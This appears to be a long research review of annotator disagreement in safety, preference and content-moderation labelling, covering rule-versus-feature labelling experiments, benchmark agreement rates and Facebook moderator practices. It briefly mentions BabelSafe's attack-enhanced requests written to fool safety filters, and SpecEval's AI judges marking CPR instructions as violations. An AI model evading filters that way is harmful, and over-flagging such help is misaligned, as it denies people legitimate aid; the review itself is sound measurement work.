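| Setting | Features that break the rule | How much more often annotators who judged only the features produced a violation |
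|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

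For each setting, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments and had crowd workers in the United States and Canada label them. The feature group did not see the rule. They answered yes or no for each feature, and the researchers recorded a violation whenever a person answered yes to at least one. The rule group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision. Each item received labels from 20 people in each group, and nobody could work in both groups for the same setting.

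In all four settings, the rule group found fewer violations than the feature group, although the two procedures should give the same result because the rule consists only of the three features. The rule group was also less likely to report the feature itself for 11 of the 12 features. The share of individual items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% of the comments to 37.8% of the meals. Among the meals that had divided the feature group, it was 63%, which suggests that the choice of question matters most on borderline cases.

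Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the groups differed because the rule group knew more about the situation, since bare shoulders can mean something different at a party than at work. A third group judged the features after reading a sentence of context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and their answers still differed from the rule group's. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

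Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If someone wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong tick is about 14%, so a low error rate per feature can lead to many violations under the if-any rule. This can't explain the whole gap, because the feature group also reported nearly every individual feature more often.

The researchers suggest that the rule group gave doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt. A wrong answer about whether a dog is large is just a wrong description, whereas a wrong verdict might make somebody lose their pet or their home. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interpret the result similarly in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, saying that annotators take account of the penalties they imagine. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, so this remains a guess. The survey of German tweets offers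 a loose parallel, since people without a definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but would have banned only 17.6%. However, those two questions weren't equivalent, because a person can think a tweet hateful and oppose banning it on principle.

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either group's labels and tested them on new items against the rule group's verdicts. Models trained on the feature group's labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as when the researchers added 20% to 40% label noise or discarded 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to the rule group's labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for a bigger model, although results on the comments varied a lot between training runs.

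This test uses the rule group's verdicts as the correct answers, so a model trained on different labels was always likely to do worse. Someone who thought the rule group too lenient could argue that the feature group's labels were the faithful application of the rule. The paper leaves open whether people should settle the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. It concludes more firmly that developers can't assume the two approaches produce the same labels. The items were hand-picked so that at least one feature was arguably present, and a random sample would probably show smaller gaps.

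Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for their feature group, which differs from Röttger's use of the word. In their terms, both of Röttger's paradigms are descriptive, because annotators in both judge what a text is like, not whether somebody broke a rule. So a company that has settled on prescriptive annotation can still ask A and B either whether the reply endorses a harmful claim or whether it breaks the rule against endorsing harmful claims. If the result carries over, the second wording will produce fewer unsafe labels. It might not carry over, since annotators may see less reason to be lenient with a chatbot than with a person.

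### When the guidelines run out

One objection to prescriptive annotation is that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to decide for themselves. The labels for those items are then personal views, but nobody has recorded them as such or considered whose views they are.

Röttger and colleagues accept most of this. They write that dataset creators can discourage subjectivity but not eliminate it, and that annotators have to use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps. They also concede that bias can persist even when the guidance is explicit, citing a study in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels without reliably removing it. They note that even long legal definitions leave room for interpretation. The ten annotators in *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) were law students working from legal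 definitions and examples, yet their first-round alpha was 0.623, a little under Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

How much the objection matters depends on how many items fall into the gaps, and the experiment with 200 tweets gives only a rough estimate of that number. With the full guidelines, two annotators still gave different labels about 6% of the time. Some of those differences were surely slips. But annotators who share a background may fill a gap in the same way, and then the gap doesn't lower the agreement score. Twenty crowd workers from the UK could have shared assumptions that a group from another country would not.

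Grouping annotators by how well they agree can also suggest shared perspectives where there may be none. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators with a codebook and a short training session marked online comments as stories or not stories, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40. The researchers sorted the annotators into two clusters by how well they agreed with one another, and found kappas of 0.50 and 0.61 within the clusters. They conclude that the disagreement reflects stable differences in perspective rather than random error. But sorting people by agreement tends to raise agreement within each cluster even if the differences are partly due to chance. A better test would be whether the same clusters appear in a new batch of comments.

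Managers can at least narrow the gaps by revising the guidelines when annotators disagree. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators labelled learners' mistakes in three batches, and discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines between batches. They chose the same error type 63% of the time in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, so part of the gain may come from a shared understanding that the guidelines don't record, and a newcomer who had only the guidelines might do worse. *Antisemitic Messages*, a guide to labelling tweets, reports success with an existing definition of antisemitism after spelling out what phrases such as "classical antisemitic stereotypes" imply.

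Projects seldom record which guideline an annotator relied on, which makes gaps in the guidelines harder to find. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that ordinary prescriptive annotation loses this information. If A and B had to name the rule behind each label, the company could see that both were relying on the word "endorse". Items for which annotators could name no rule would be gaps. However, as the same paper notes, an annotator can pick the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

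Fleisig and colleagues observe that many labelling tasks mix the two paradigms, and that the limits of acceptable disagreement are usually unstated. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues want project managers to set such limits in advance and write them down. The chatbot company could require annotators to judge the reply and not the user's message, count any departure from that as an error, and ask for their personal views on whether changing the subject is good enough. This seems better than acting as if the rule already settled the question, although the company must still decide what its chatbot should do.

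If annotators always use personal judgement where the guidelines leave gaps, it matters who they are even in a prescriptive project. Bhandari thinks it matters much less there, and accepts hiring people without relevant life experience when the codebook is precise, because strict guidelines would produce high agreement in most instances. Röttger and colleagues recommend annotators with varied backgrounds and experiences even when the guidelines discourage subjectivity. Their advice looks safer, since annotators who share one outlook can agree perfectly about a case that the guidelines never mention.

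## How often do annotators disagree about safety and preference labels?

Two people who compare the same pairs of chatbot replies typically agree on 60% to 80% of them. These preference labels mostly record personal judgements, even when annotators have guidelines. Safety labels usually depend on a written rule, and published agreement rates for rule-based labels run from about 70% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from which items the researchers chose and how they calculated agreement.

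### Preference labels

The best-known figures come from the InstructGPT team, which found in 2022 that its screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher rate is a little surprising because the test had partly selected people for agreement with the researchers, but the two groups may not have compared the same replies.

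Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and crowd workers. The workers picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic chose the workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were, and did not filter them by agreement.

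These agreement rates look weaker after correcting for chance. If we ignore ties, 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, and 77.3% to about 0.55.

Annotators disagree partly because an overall preference combines several judgements. Crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. Annotators who have to choose between a helpful but risky reply and a safe but useless one weigh the two qualities differently.

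Newer figures come from projects with different annotators and instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had students relabel some of Anthropic's data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared new human labels with the original ones, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) supplied a written criterion for every item. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, asked the same people for their judgments twice.

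| Data | Who labelled | Instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 people on a graduate course, two per pair | Judge "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined | 59% (kappa 0.40) |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | People working without help from language models | Label the pairs afresh | 76% to 81% with the original labels |
| *Omni-Reward* | A small group of PhD students | Apply the criterion written for that item | Alpha 0.701 |
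| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, twice, three days apart | Pick the answer they would prefer to receive | 68.0% with their own earlier choice |

*TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, also reports human agreement close to 80%.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators could choose reply A, reply B or no preference. They agreed on 59% of the pairs. In 22%, they differed only in that one of them had no preference, and in the remaining 19% they chose opposite replies.

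The same annotators also scored each reply on its own, at a different time. A person's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice in only 60% of cases, about as often as two different people agreed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are inherently ambiguous, because only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided annotators in one format also did so in the other. But with two annotators per pair, a strong split can easily arise by chance, and chance splits would rarely recur on the same pair. Distinguishing these explanations requires many ratings per pair, which *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected for open-ended questions. On some pairs, its annotators' choices were spread almost evenly across all the options, so at least some replies do divide people.

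*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people gave the same preferences again three days later. Of the 29 replies that people had first called slightly better, they preferred the same one again in only 17 cases (58.6%). In the other 46 comparisons, they kept to the same side about 74% of the time. The sample is tiny, but if people are this inconsistent about their own preferences, two people should agree roughly 60% to 75% of the time, even if their tastes are much the same.

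### BabelSafe: ten people and one rule

BabelSafe, a 2026 benchmark, tests more directly whether people apply a written safety rule the same way. Its developers used language models to extract rules from 17 laws, guidelines and policy documents, and to write requests and chatbot replies that break or respect each rule. Several models then labelled every item, and the developers kept only those on which a majority agreed.

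To check those labels, the developers hired people whose first or primary language matched the text. They drew 20 items of each of four types in each of 13 language settings, which makes 1,040 items, and ten people judged each one. Annotators saw the item, its risk category and the relevant rule, and answered whether the item broke the rule. The four types were:

- seed requests, which break or respect a rule fairly plainly
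- refined requests, which hide the same purpose in professional or bureaucratic language
- attack-enhanced requests, which add text designed to fool a safety filter
- replies from a chatbot

The table gives the percentage of individual judgements that matched the dataset's label.

| Language setting | Seed requests | Refined requests | Attack-enhanced requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 72.5 |
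| Chinese | 91.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 75.0 |
| Dutch | 88.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| English | 91.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| French (France) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| French (Canada) | 88.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 72.0 |
| German | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 73.5 |
| Italian | 88.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| Japanese | 88.0 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Korean | 86.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Portuguese | 87.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
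| Spanish | 85.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Turkish | 85.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Average | 88.1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 72.6 |

The type of item matters far more than the language. The drop from seed requests to replies appears in all 13 settings. Gaps of a few points between languages could easily be chance, since each figure rests on only 200 judgements, and the rules also differ between jurisdictions.

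The replies were designed to be hard to label. To produce safe ones, the developers told the model to avoid openly refusing, to seem engaged at first, and then to steer gradually away from the harmful request. A and B disagreed over a similar deflection in the invented example. The instructions may also have widened the gap, because the models that produced the labels were told to mark ambiguous cases safe, while the human instructions covered content that breaks the rule, follows it or is unrelated to it, but gave no default for ambiguous cases.

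Merging the ten answers for each reply helped only partly. The majority of annotators matched the dataset's label on 82.7% of the replies, or about 215 of 260. The other 45 include five-to-five ties and replies on which most annotators rejected the label, but the developers did not publish the number of ties separately. If every reply had been equally hard, the majority would have matched about 89% of the labels, so disagreement was probably concentrated on certain replies. A larger group of annotators might not have agreed with the dataset's labels for those replies either.

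In what appears to be an earlier version of the benchmark, annotators who saw only the item and the rule matched the label 68.9% of the time. When they also saw a written explanation of the label, the figure rose to 94.3%. The developers take this as evidence that the labels are sound, but the higher figure may largely measure how persuasive the explanations were, because the models that wrote such explanations were told to treat the label as correct and justify it.

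### Other written policies

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. *CompOrca* (2026) sorts chatbot replies by whether they comply with the user's request, and its codebook has rules for awkward cases. For example, choosing "not enough information" in a multiple-choice question counts as compliance if that was one of the options. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a reply committed one specific written violation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used a looser question, asking crowd workers to score how well replies supported the user's own agency.

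| Data | Who labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca* | Two annotators, 150 items | 96.7% (kappa 0.933) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Six annotators, 90 items, two per item | Kappa within 0.05 of 0.71 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | 468 crowd workers, 900 replies, about five per reply | Alpha 0.320 between one person and the average of the others |

Annotators can answer the wrong question even when they have a policy and a rubric. For *PAM* (2025), which trains filters to enforce a given policy, three experienced annotators rated each reply's compliance from 1 to 5. In a pilot on 20 examples, they tended to confuse compliance with general quality, and they marked replies down for faults in the user's prompt. The researchers corrected both habits in a messaging channel during the study. The DICES raters who judged the user's words made an error much like the second.

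### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for its 5,000 conversations. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular replies met 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these judgements.

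The data contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Of these cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context.

The physicians' agreement rate was 77.5%, but they marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, so they would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa over the whole set is therefore only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. This range is lower than 77.5%, probably because it refers to macro-F1, which gives the rarer "not met" grades as much weight as the common "met" ones. Macro-F1 between physicians ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes.

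Missing information contributes more to disagreement than a few unusual graders do. Graders split on 28.0% of the conversations that a separate panel of physicians had tagged as lacking context or ambiguously phrased. They split on 13.4% of conversations where the only uncertainty was an open medical question, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and differences in overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades.

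Physicians may agree more easily that a reply should acknowledge an unsettled question than on how it should handle incomplete information. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

### Company behaviour specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models against the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish on how their models should behave, using language models as judges. Under OpenAI's document, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which Ahmed and colleagues think followed the document's wording at the expense of its purpose.

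Two people could easily disagree about such a reply for the same reason. The audit's adherence scores don't show how often they would, because models produced them. There are few published figures for human agreement on a company's own specification.

In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), experts checked replies against lists of specifications for particular scenarios. The paper reports a kappa of 0.86 between the experts and a language model. But the researchers divided the replies among three experts, so the study does not show whether the experts would have agreed with each other.

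### Why the figures cannot be ranked

A dataset with higher raw agreement than another can have lower chance-corrected agreement. Two annotators checked 400 situations for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should use what it remembers of a user's preferences. On one check they agreed 97.75% of the time, slightly more than the annotators of *CompOrca*. But their kappa was −0.010, because nearly every situation passed and chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Chance would have produced only about 51% agreement in *CompOrca*, where the researchers had deliberately included many refusals.

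The figures also differ in what they compare annotators with. BabelSafe's 72.6% for replies is agreement with the dataset's label. That figure alone is consistent with two annotators agreeing with each other anywhere from about 56% to 100% of the time, since ten people can all reject a label. Anthropic compared workers with researchers, and *HumanAgencyBench* compared each person with an average, which varies less than another individual's judgements.

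Agreement scores also depend on which items researchers include. BabelSafe deliberately uses replies near the boundary of a rule, which lowers its score. *Omni-Reward*, by contrast, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs on which annotators differed most, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 without any change to the labels.

Agreement also depends on whether annotators can answer "no preference" and how that answer is counted. In the same study, agreement rises from 59% to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either reply. Forcing annotators to choose one of the two replies would give about 65% if undecided annotators guessed at random.

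## Do content moderators apply the same community standards in the same way?

Content moderators are annotators whose labels have direct effects. When a moderator marks a Facebook post as a violation, the post usually comes down, and the company wants every moderator to treat the same post in the same way. They don't always do so, but it is hard to find out how often they differ because the published percentages measure different things. Some compare a moderator's decision with a later decision by the company's own checkers. Others give the share of disputed decisions that were reversed. Very few show how often two people disagree about the same post, which is what most agreement rates for safety and preference labels measure.

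### From public standards to working rules

Much of the first-hand reporting concerns Facebook. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, described how the company writes its rules in a note of November 2018 (copy in Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). The public Community Standards ban content that glorifies violence or celebrates suffering. For moderators, the company turned this ban into a list of 18 types of content to remove, including visible internal organs and charred or burning people. Zuckerberg wrote that such guidelines exist to reduce subjectivity. Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, similarly told Barrett (2020) that the rules were meant to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Barrett interviewed her for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study from New York University's Stern business school.

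The Guardian published many of Facebook's internal documents in 2017, and Facebook released guidelines publicly in April 2018. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Moderators there still used an internal version of the standards that was longer than the public one, along with a 15,000-word supplement called "Known Questions", which the company had recently merged into the internal guidelines to make it easier to search.

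Detailed rules can lead to decisions that moderators find odd. One Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, left up a post that called for the sterilisation of autistic people, because autism was not a "protected characteristic" under the policy. The same post about men would have been removed. A year later, Barrett listed disability among the characteristics that Facebook protected, so the rule may have changed, or the Phoenix moderators may have been reading it narrowly.

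### Training and scoring

Training at Phoenix lasted about four weeks, and trainees had to judge unfamiliar posts in front of the class. Christopher Gray, who joined the contractor CPL Resources in Dublin in 2017, told Barrett that he got eight days of "pretty cursory" slides. Facebook says moderators receive extensive training with hands-on practice and continuing support. If the Phoenix and Dublin accounts are both accurate, moderators were enforcing the same global standards after quite different amounts of training.

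At Phoenix, moderators decided whether each post broke the standards and, if so, which rule it broke. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Out of about 1,500 decisions a week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 for a second Cognizant employee to check, and full-time Facebook staff then checked some of that employee's decisions. The target for the resulting "accuracy" score was 95%, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton's article appeared. The target may later have been higher, since Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, citing Newton's follow-up article, reported that Cognizant's Tampa site regularly missed a target of 98%.

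A weekly sample of 60 posts is small for judging one person. A moderator who matches the checkers on 95% of posts in the long run would still score below 95% in about one week in three, while one who matches them on only 92% would reach the target in more than a quarter of weeks. Moderators who missed the target risked losing their jobs, so they had good reason to contest individual errors, which they called "getting the point back". A former checker told Newton that moderators had waited for him in the car park and threatened to beat him up over his rulings. Checkers under that sort of pressure may not always record the errors they see.

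Miguel objected that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the checker both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the score counted it as correct. A second check by Facebook's own staff reduced the problem of agreement on the wrong label but did not remove it, because the staff looked at only some of the decisions.

The score also counts chance matches. A Cognizant policy manager told Newton, with the head of the site present, that most of what moderators saw was mild. If a moderator and a checker each found violations in 10% of posts, a score of 92% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody published the share of violations and the score also covered which rule moderators chose.

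### Error rates against an in-house answer

The best-known error rate for human moderators comes from the same note by Zuckerberg. He wrote that, depending on the type of content, review teams "make the wrong call in more than 1 out of every 10 cases". He did not explain how the company measured this, though it is fairly consistent with the Phoenix scores. Barrett multiplied the rate by three million posts a day and got 300,000 mistakes a day.

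That estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. Barrett's three million is the number of items that users and software flagged each day, but Zuckerberg wrote that the teams reviewed more than two million a day, which would give at least 200,000 mistakes. These would include violations that moderators left up as well as harmless posts that they took down. Some of the "wrong calls" may be different readings of an unclear rule. Zuckerberg maintained that the vast majority of mistakes came from applying the policies' nuances, not from disagreement about what the policies should be.

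Meta's later statements mostly concern wrongful removals. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that error rates were "still too high" and that harmless content came down too often, according to a Verge story excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech. It cut back proactive enforcement and, according to Tech Policy Press, relaxed its rules on derogatory language. It then claimed that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By August, Meta claimed in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that the reduction was more than 75%.

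These reductions don't show that moderators became more accurate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the 50%, and reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between those two quarters. If a company removes half as many posts and the same share of its removals are wrong, it makes half as many wrongful removals. Looser rules also change which removals count as mistakes.

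Meta has since published a rate, which is more informative. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of posts it acted on that actually broke its rules. To estimate this, people label a sample of those posts again. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta doesn't say there how often the third person is needed, although that number would come close to measuring disagreement between moderators.

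Meta's first results for precision, the share of removals that were correct, appeared in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision doesn't count violations that stay up, which Meta estimates separately through prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts.

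Prevalence estimates also depend on people's labels, which change over time. On Instagram, the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. If that explanation is right, the change in labelling alone raised the estimate by about half. Under an accuracy score based on the older labels, a moderator would have been marked wrong for applying the interpretation that was later approved.

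Precision also doesn't measure how accurate human moderators are, because software makes most of the removals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, gives figures for posts removed in the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages below are calculated from these figures.

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
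| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23.8 million | 81% |

People still decided most cases about bullying and threats, which depend heavily on the wording and the relationship between the users. A global precision of 91% could hide a much lower figure for those rules. TikTok's reported rate is an even weaker measure of human consistency because it covers decisions made by automated systems. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Global Dating Insights.

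### Decisions reversed on appeal

Users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Across the EU's dispute bodies, eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms' decisions were reversed in 52% of resolved disputes, from more than 1,800 cases.

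A 52% reversal rate does not mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong, because people who think a platform has treated them unfairly are much more likely to complain. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and is wrong about 9,000 of them, in line with Meta's precision figure. If 10% of the wrongly treated users complain and 1% of the others do, the dispute body receives 900 justified complaints and 910 unjustified ones. It would reverse about half of the disputed decisions even though the platform was right 91% of the time. The real complaint rates could be quite different, in which case a much more or much less accurate platform could have the same 52% reversal rate.

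Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a mix of cases, including removed posts, posts that a platform left up and suspended accounts. A reversal shows that a second reader with more time reached a different conclusion on one contested case, but not what another moderator would have done with the same post in the same queue.

### Several people judging the same comment

To measure disagreement between moderators directly, researchers need several people to label the same posts under the same rules. Ross and colleagues did this in their survey of German tweets, using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Agreement was low, but the participants were not trained moderators. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison. It uses 4,583 comments from Twitch, a live-streaming platform where streamers set the rules for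 their own channels and moderators enforce them. Every comment had led to a penalty, such as a ban or a temporary suspension from the chat. The researchers left out comments penalised within a second because a bot had probably handled them.

The researchers derived 15 categories from 329 written rules of the top 200 streamers, including harassment, spam, begging and telling the streamer how to play. Three annotators then decided which rule or rules each comment had broken. All three spoke fluent English and spent at least ten hours a week on live-streaming platforms. They labelled each comment first on its own, then with up to two minutes of the preceding chat, and finally with the video as well.

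| What the annotators saw | All three chose exactly the same rules | All three had at least one rule in common |
|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 39.7% | 54.1% |
| Comment and chat | 41.1% | 75.0% |
| Comment, chat and video | 40.7% | 75.2% |

When annotators could read the chat, the share of comments for which they chose at least one rule in common rose by 21 percentage points, most likely because without that context they often couldn't tell what was wrong. The share labelled "non-identifiable" fell from 32.9% to 8.5%. Some categories hardly appeared without the chat, such as mentioning another streamer, which rose from 0.7% of comments to 10.6%. Annotators more often agreed on the main offence but still disagreed about which other rules a comment had broken, so exact agreement barely changed. Adding video made almost no difference.

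The same three people labelled the comments at every stage, so some of the gain could come from seeing a comment a second time. The percentages are not corrected for chance. The annotators also knew that a moderator had already acted, so they were explaining a penalty, which is easier than deciding whether to impose one. Even so, 7.5% of the comments remained unexplained after the video. Moon and colleagues suggest that some of these penalties were mistakes, and that others punished something said more than two minutes earlier.

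The result may apply less well to ordinary posts. Most of the Twitch comments had fewer than four words, and Moon and colleagues note that earlier studies of slower online conversations found few cases where context changed whether a comment was toxic. But the result is still relevant to the Phoenix scoring system, where a moderator lost a point for picking a different rule from the checker.

The study also compares the streamers' written rules with what moderators penalised. Rules against discrimination made up 14.0% of the written rules, but violations of them made up only 2.3% of the labelled comments. For controversial topics, the shares were 5.5% and 0.9%. Moon and colleagues see a similar pattern on Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce rules on off-topic posts and privacy relatively little. Moderators may be lax about some rules, but it is equally possible that few people break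 them or that bots had already caught the obvious cases.

### Why decisions drift apart

Moderators in different places, or on different days, may be applying different rules. At Phoenix, official policy changes arrived every other Wednesday, but smaller instructions came almost daily, often through an internal version of Facebook's news feed that didn't show posts chronologically. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of the feed. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Two moderators who judged that video in the same hour could have disagreed even though both were following instructions.

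A revised rule can also depend on details that may not appear in the post. In January 2019 Facebook told moderators to take recent romantic trouble into account when someone expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules unless the writer had just mentioned a break-up. A moderator who had missed the update would have removed the post in either case.

Time pressure also affects how moderators apply the standards. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. Gray told Barrett that moderators in Dublin were expected to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each post, which came to 600 to 800 posts in a shift. At an ordinary reading speed, "Known Questions" alone would take about an hour to read, so moderators must mostly have worked from memory. They could ask a more experienced colleague, but this took time, and managers wanted an explanation if Miguel's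 daily total fell into the 200s. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors don't enforce quotas and encourage moderators to take as long as they need. Both accounts could be true, since a moderator who has to explain a low total may hurry even without a formal quota.

In 2020 Facebook's moderators understood more than 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100. For the rest, moderators relied on the company's translation software. Two moderators who read the same faulty translation may well agree, so translation errors don't necessarily lower agreement scores. Meta now gives some reviewers a tool that highlights slurs for their region, along with notes that explain particular words. Reviewers must still judge whether someone is using a slur or condemning it, which Zuckerberg gave as an example of a hard case.

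Some exceptions are not in the public rules, or were not at the time. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam, which clearly broke its rules on nudity. After a public outcry, it restored the picture and created an exception for newsworthy content. Contractors also made up their own rules. Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from sending questions to Facebook, and when the standards did not cover images of erotic choking, a team leader in Phoenix decided they could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. There is no reason to expect a moderator in Dublin to have used the same test.

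Platforms can force some decisions to match. When several people in the EU report the same Facebook post as illegal, Meta applies the first moderator's decision to the duplicate reports to avoid conflicting outcomes. However, any mistake by the first moderator then applies to everyone who reported the post.

### The argument from scale

The companies usually answer that some error is unavoidable at their size. Zuckerberg wrote in the 2018 note that even an error rate of one in 100 would produce a very large number of mistakes, and that people are less consistent than computers at repetitive tasks. When Barrett asked Bickert about the one-in-ten rate, she replied, "We still have enforcement problems. You're going to hear that across the industry." Meta also says that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

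That last percentage is consistent with Meta's data but not very informative, because nobody would have considered removing most of those posts. The rate of one removal in ten is more relevant. Scale explains why there are so many mistakes in total, but it only partly explains the rate. It makes the rules harder to write, since they have to cover billions of posts in very different places. But managers decide how much time to allow per post and how to order the instructions in a feed, and a company of any size could change both. Barrett recommended that Facebook double its number of moderators and employ them directly, so that they would have longer to consider difficult posts. The study did not test how far this would lower the error rate.

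Meta is moving more of the work to AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company claims that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Counting those mistakes required a correct label for each post, so the comparison can be no more reliable than the people or procedures that supplied the labels.

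## Does an annotator's demographic group predict the label?

Demographic groups differ somewhat in their average labels, but an annotator's age, gender or ethnicity poorly predicts how they will label a particular item. The most convincing group differences concern content about the groups themselves, such as racial stereotypes. Some of the more striking findings about narrow groups are based on ten people or fewer.

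### How the DICES data were made

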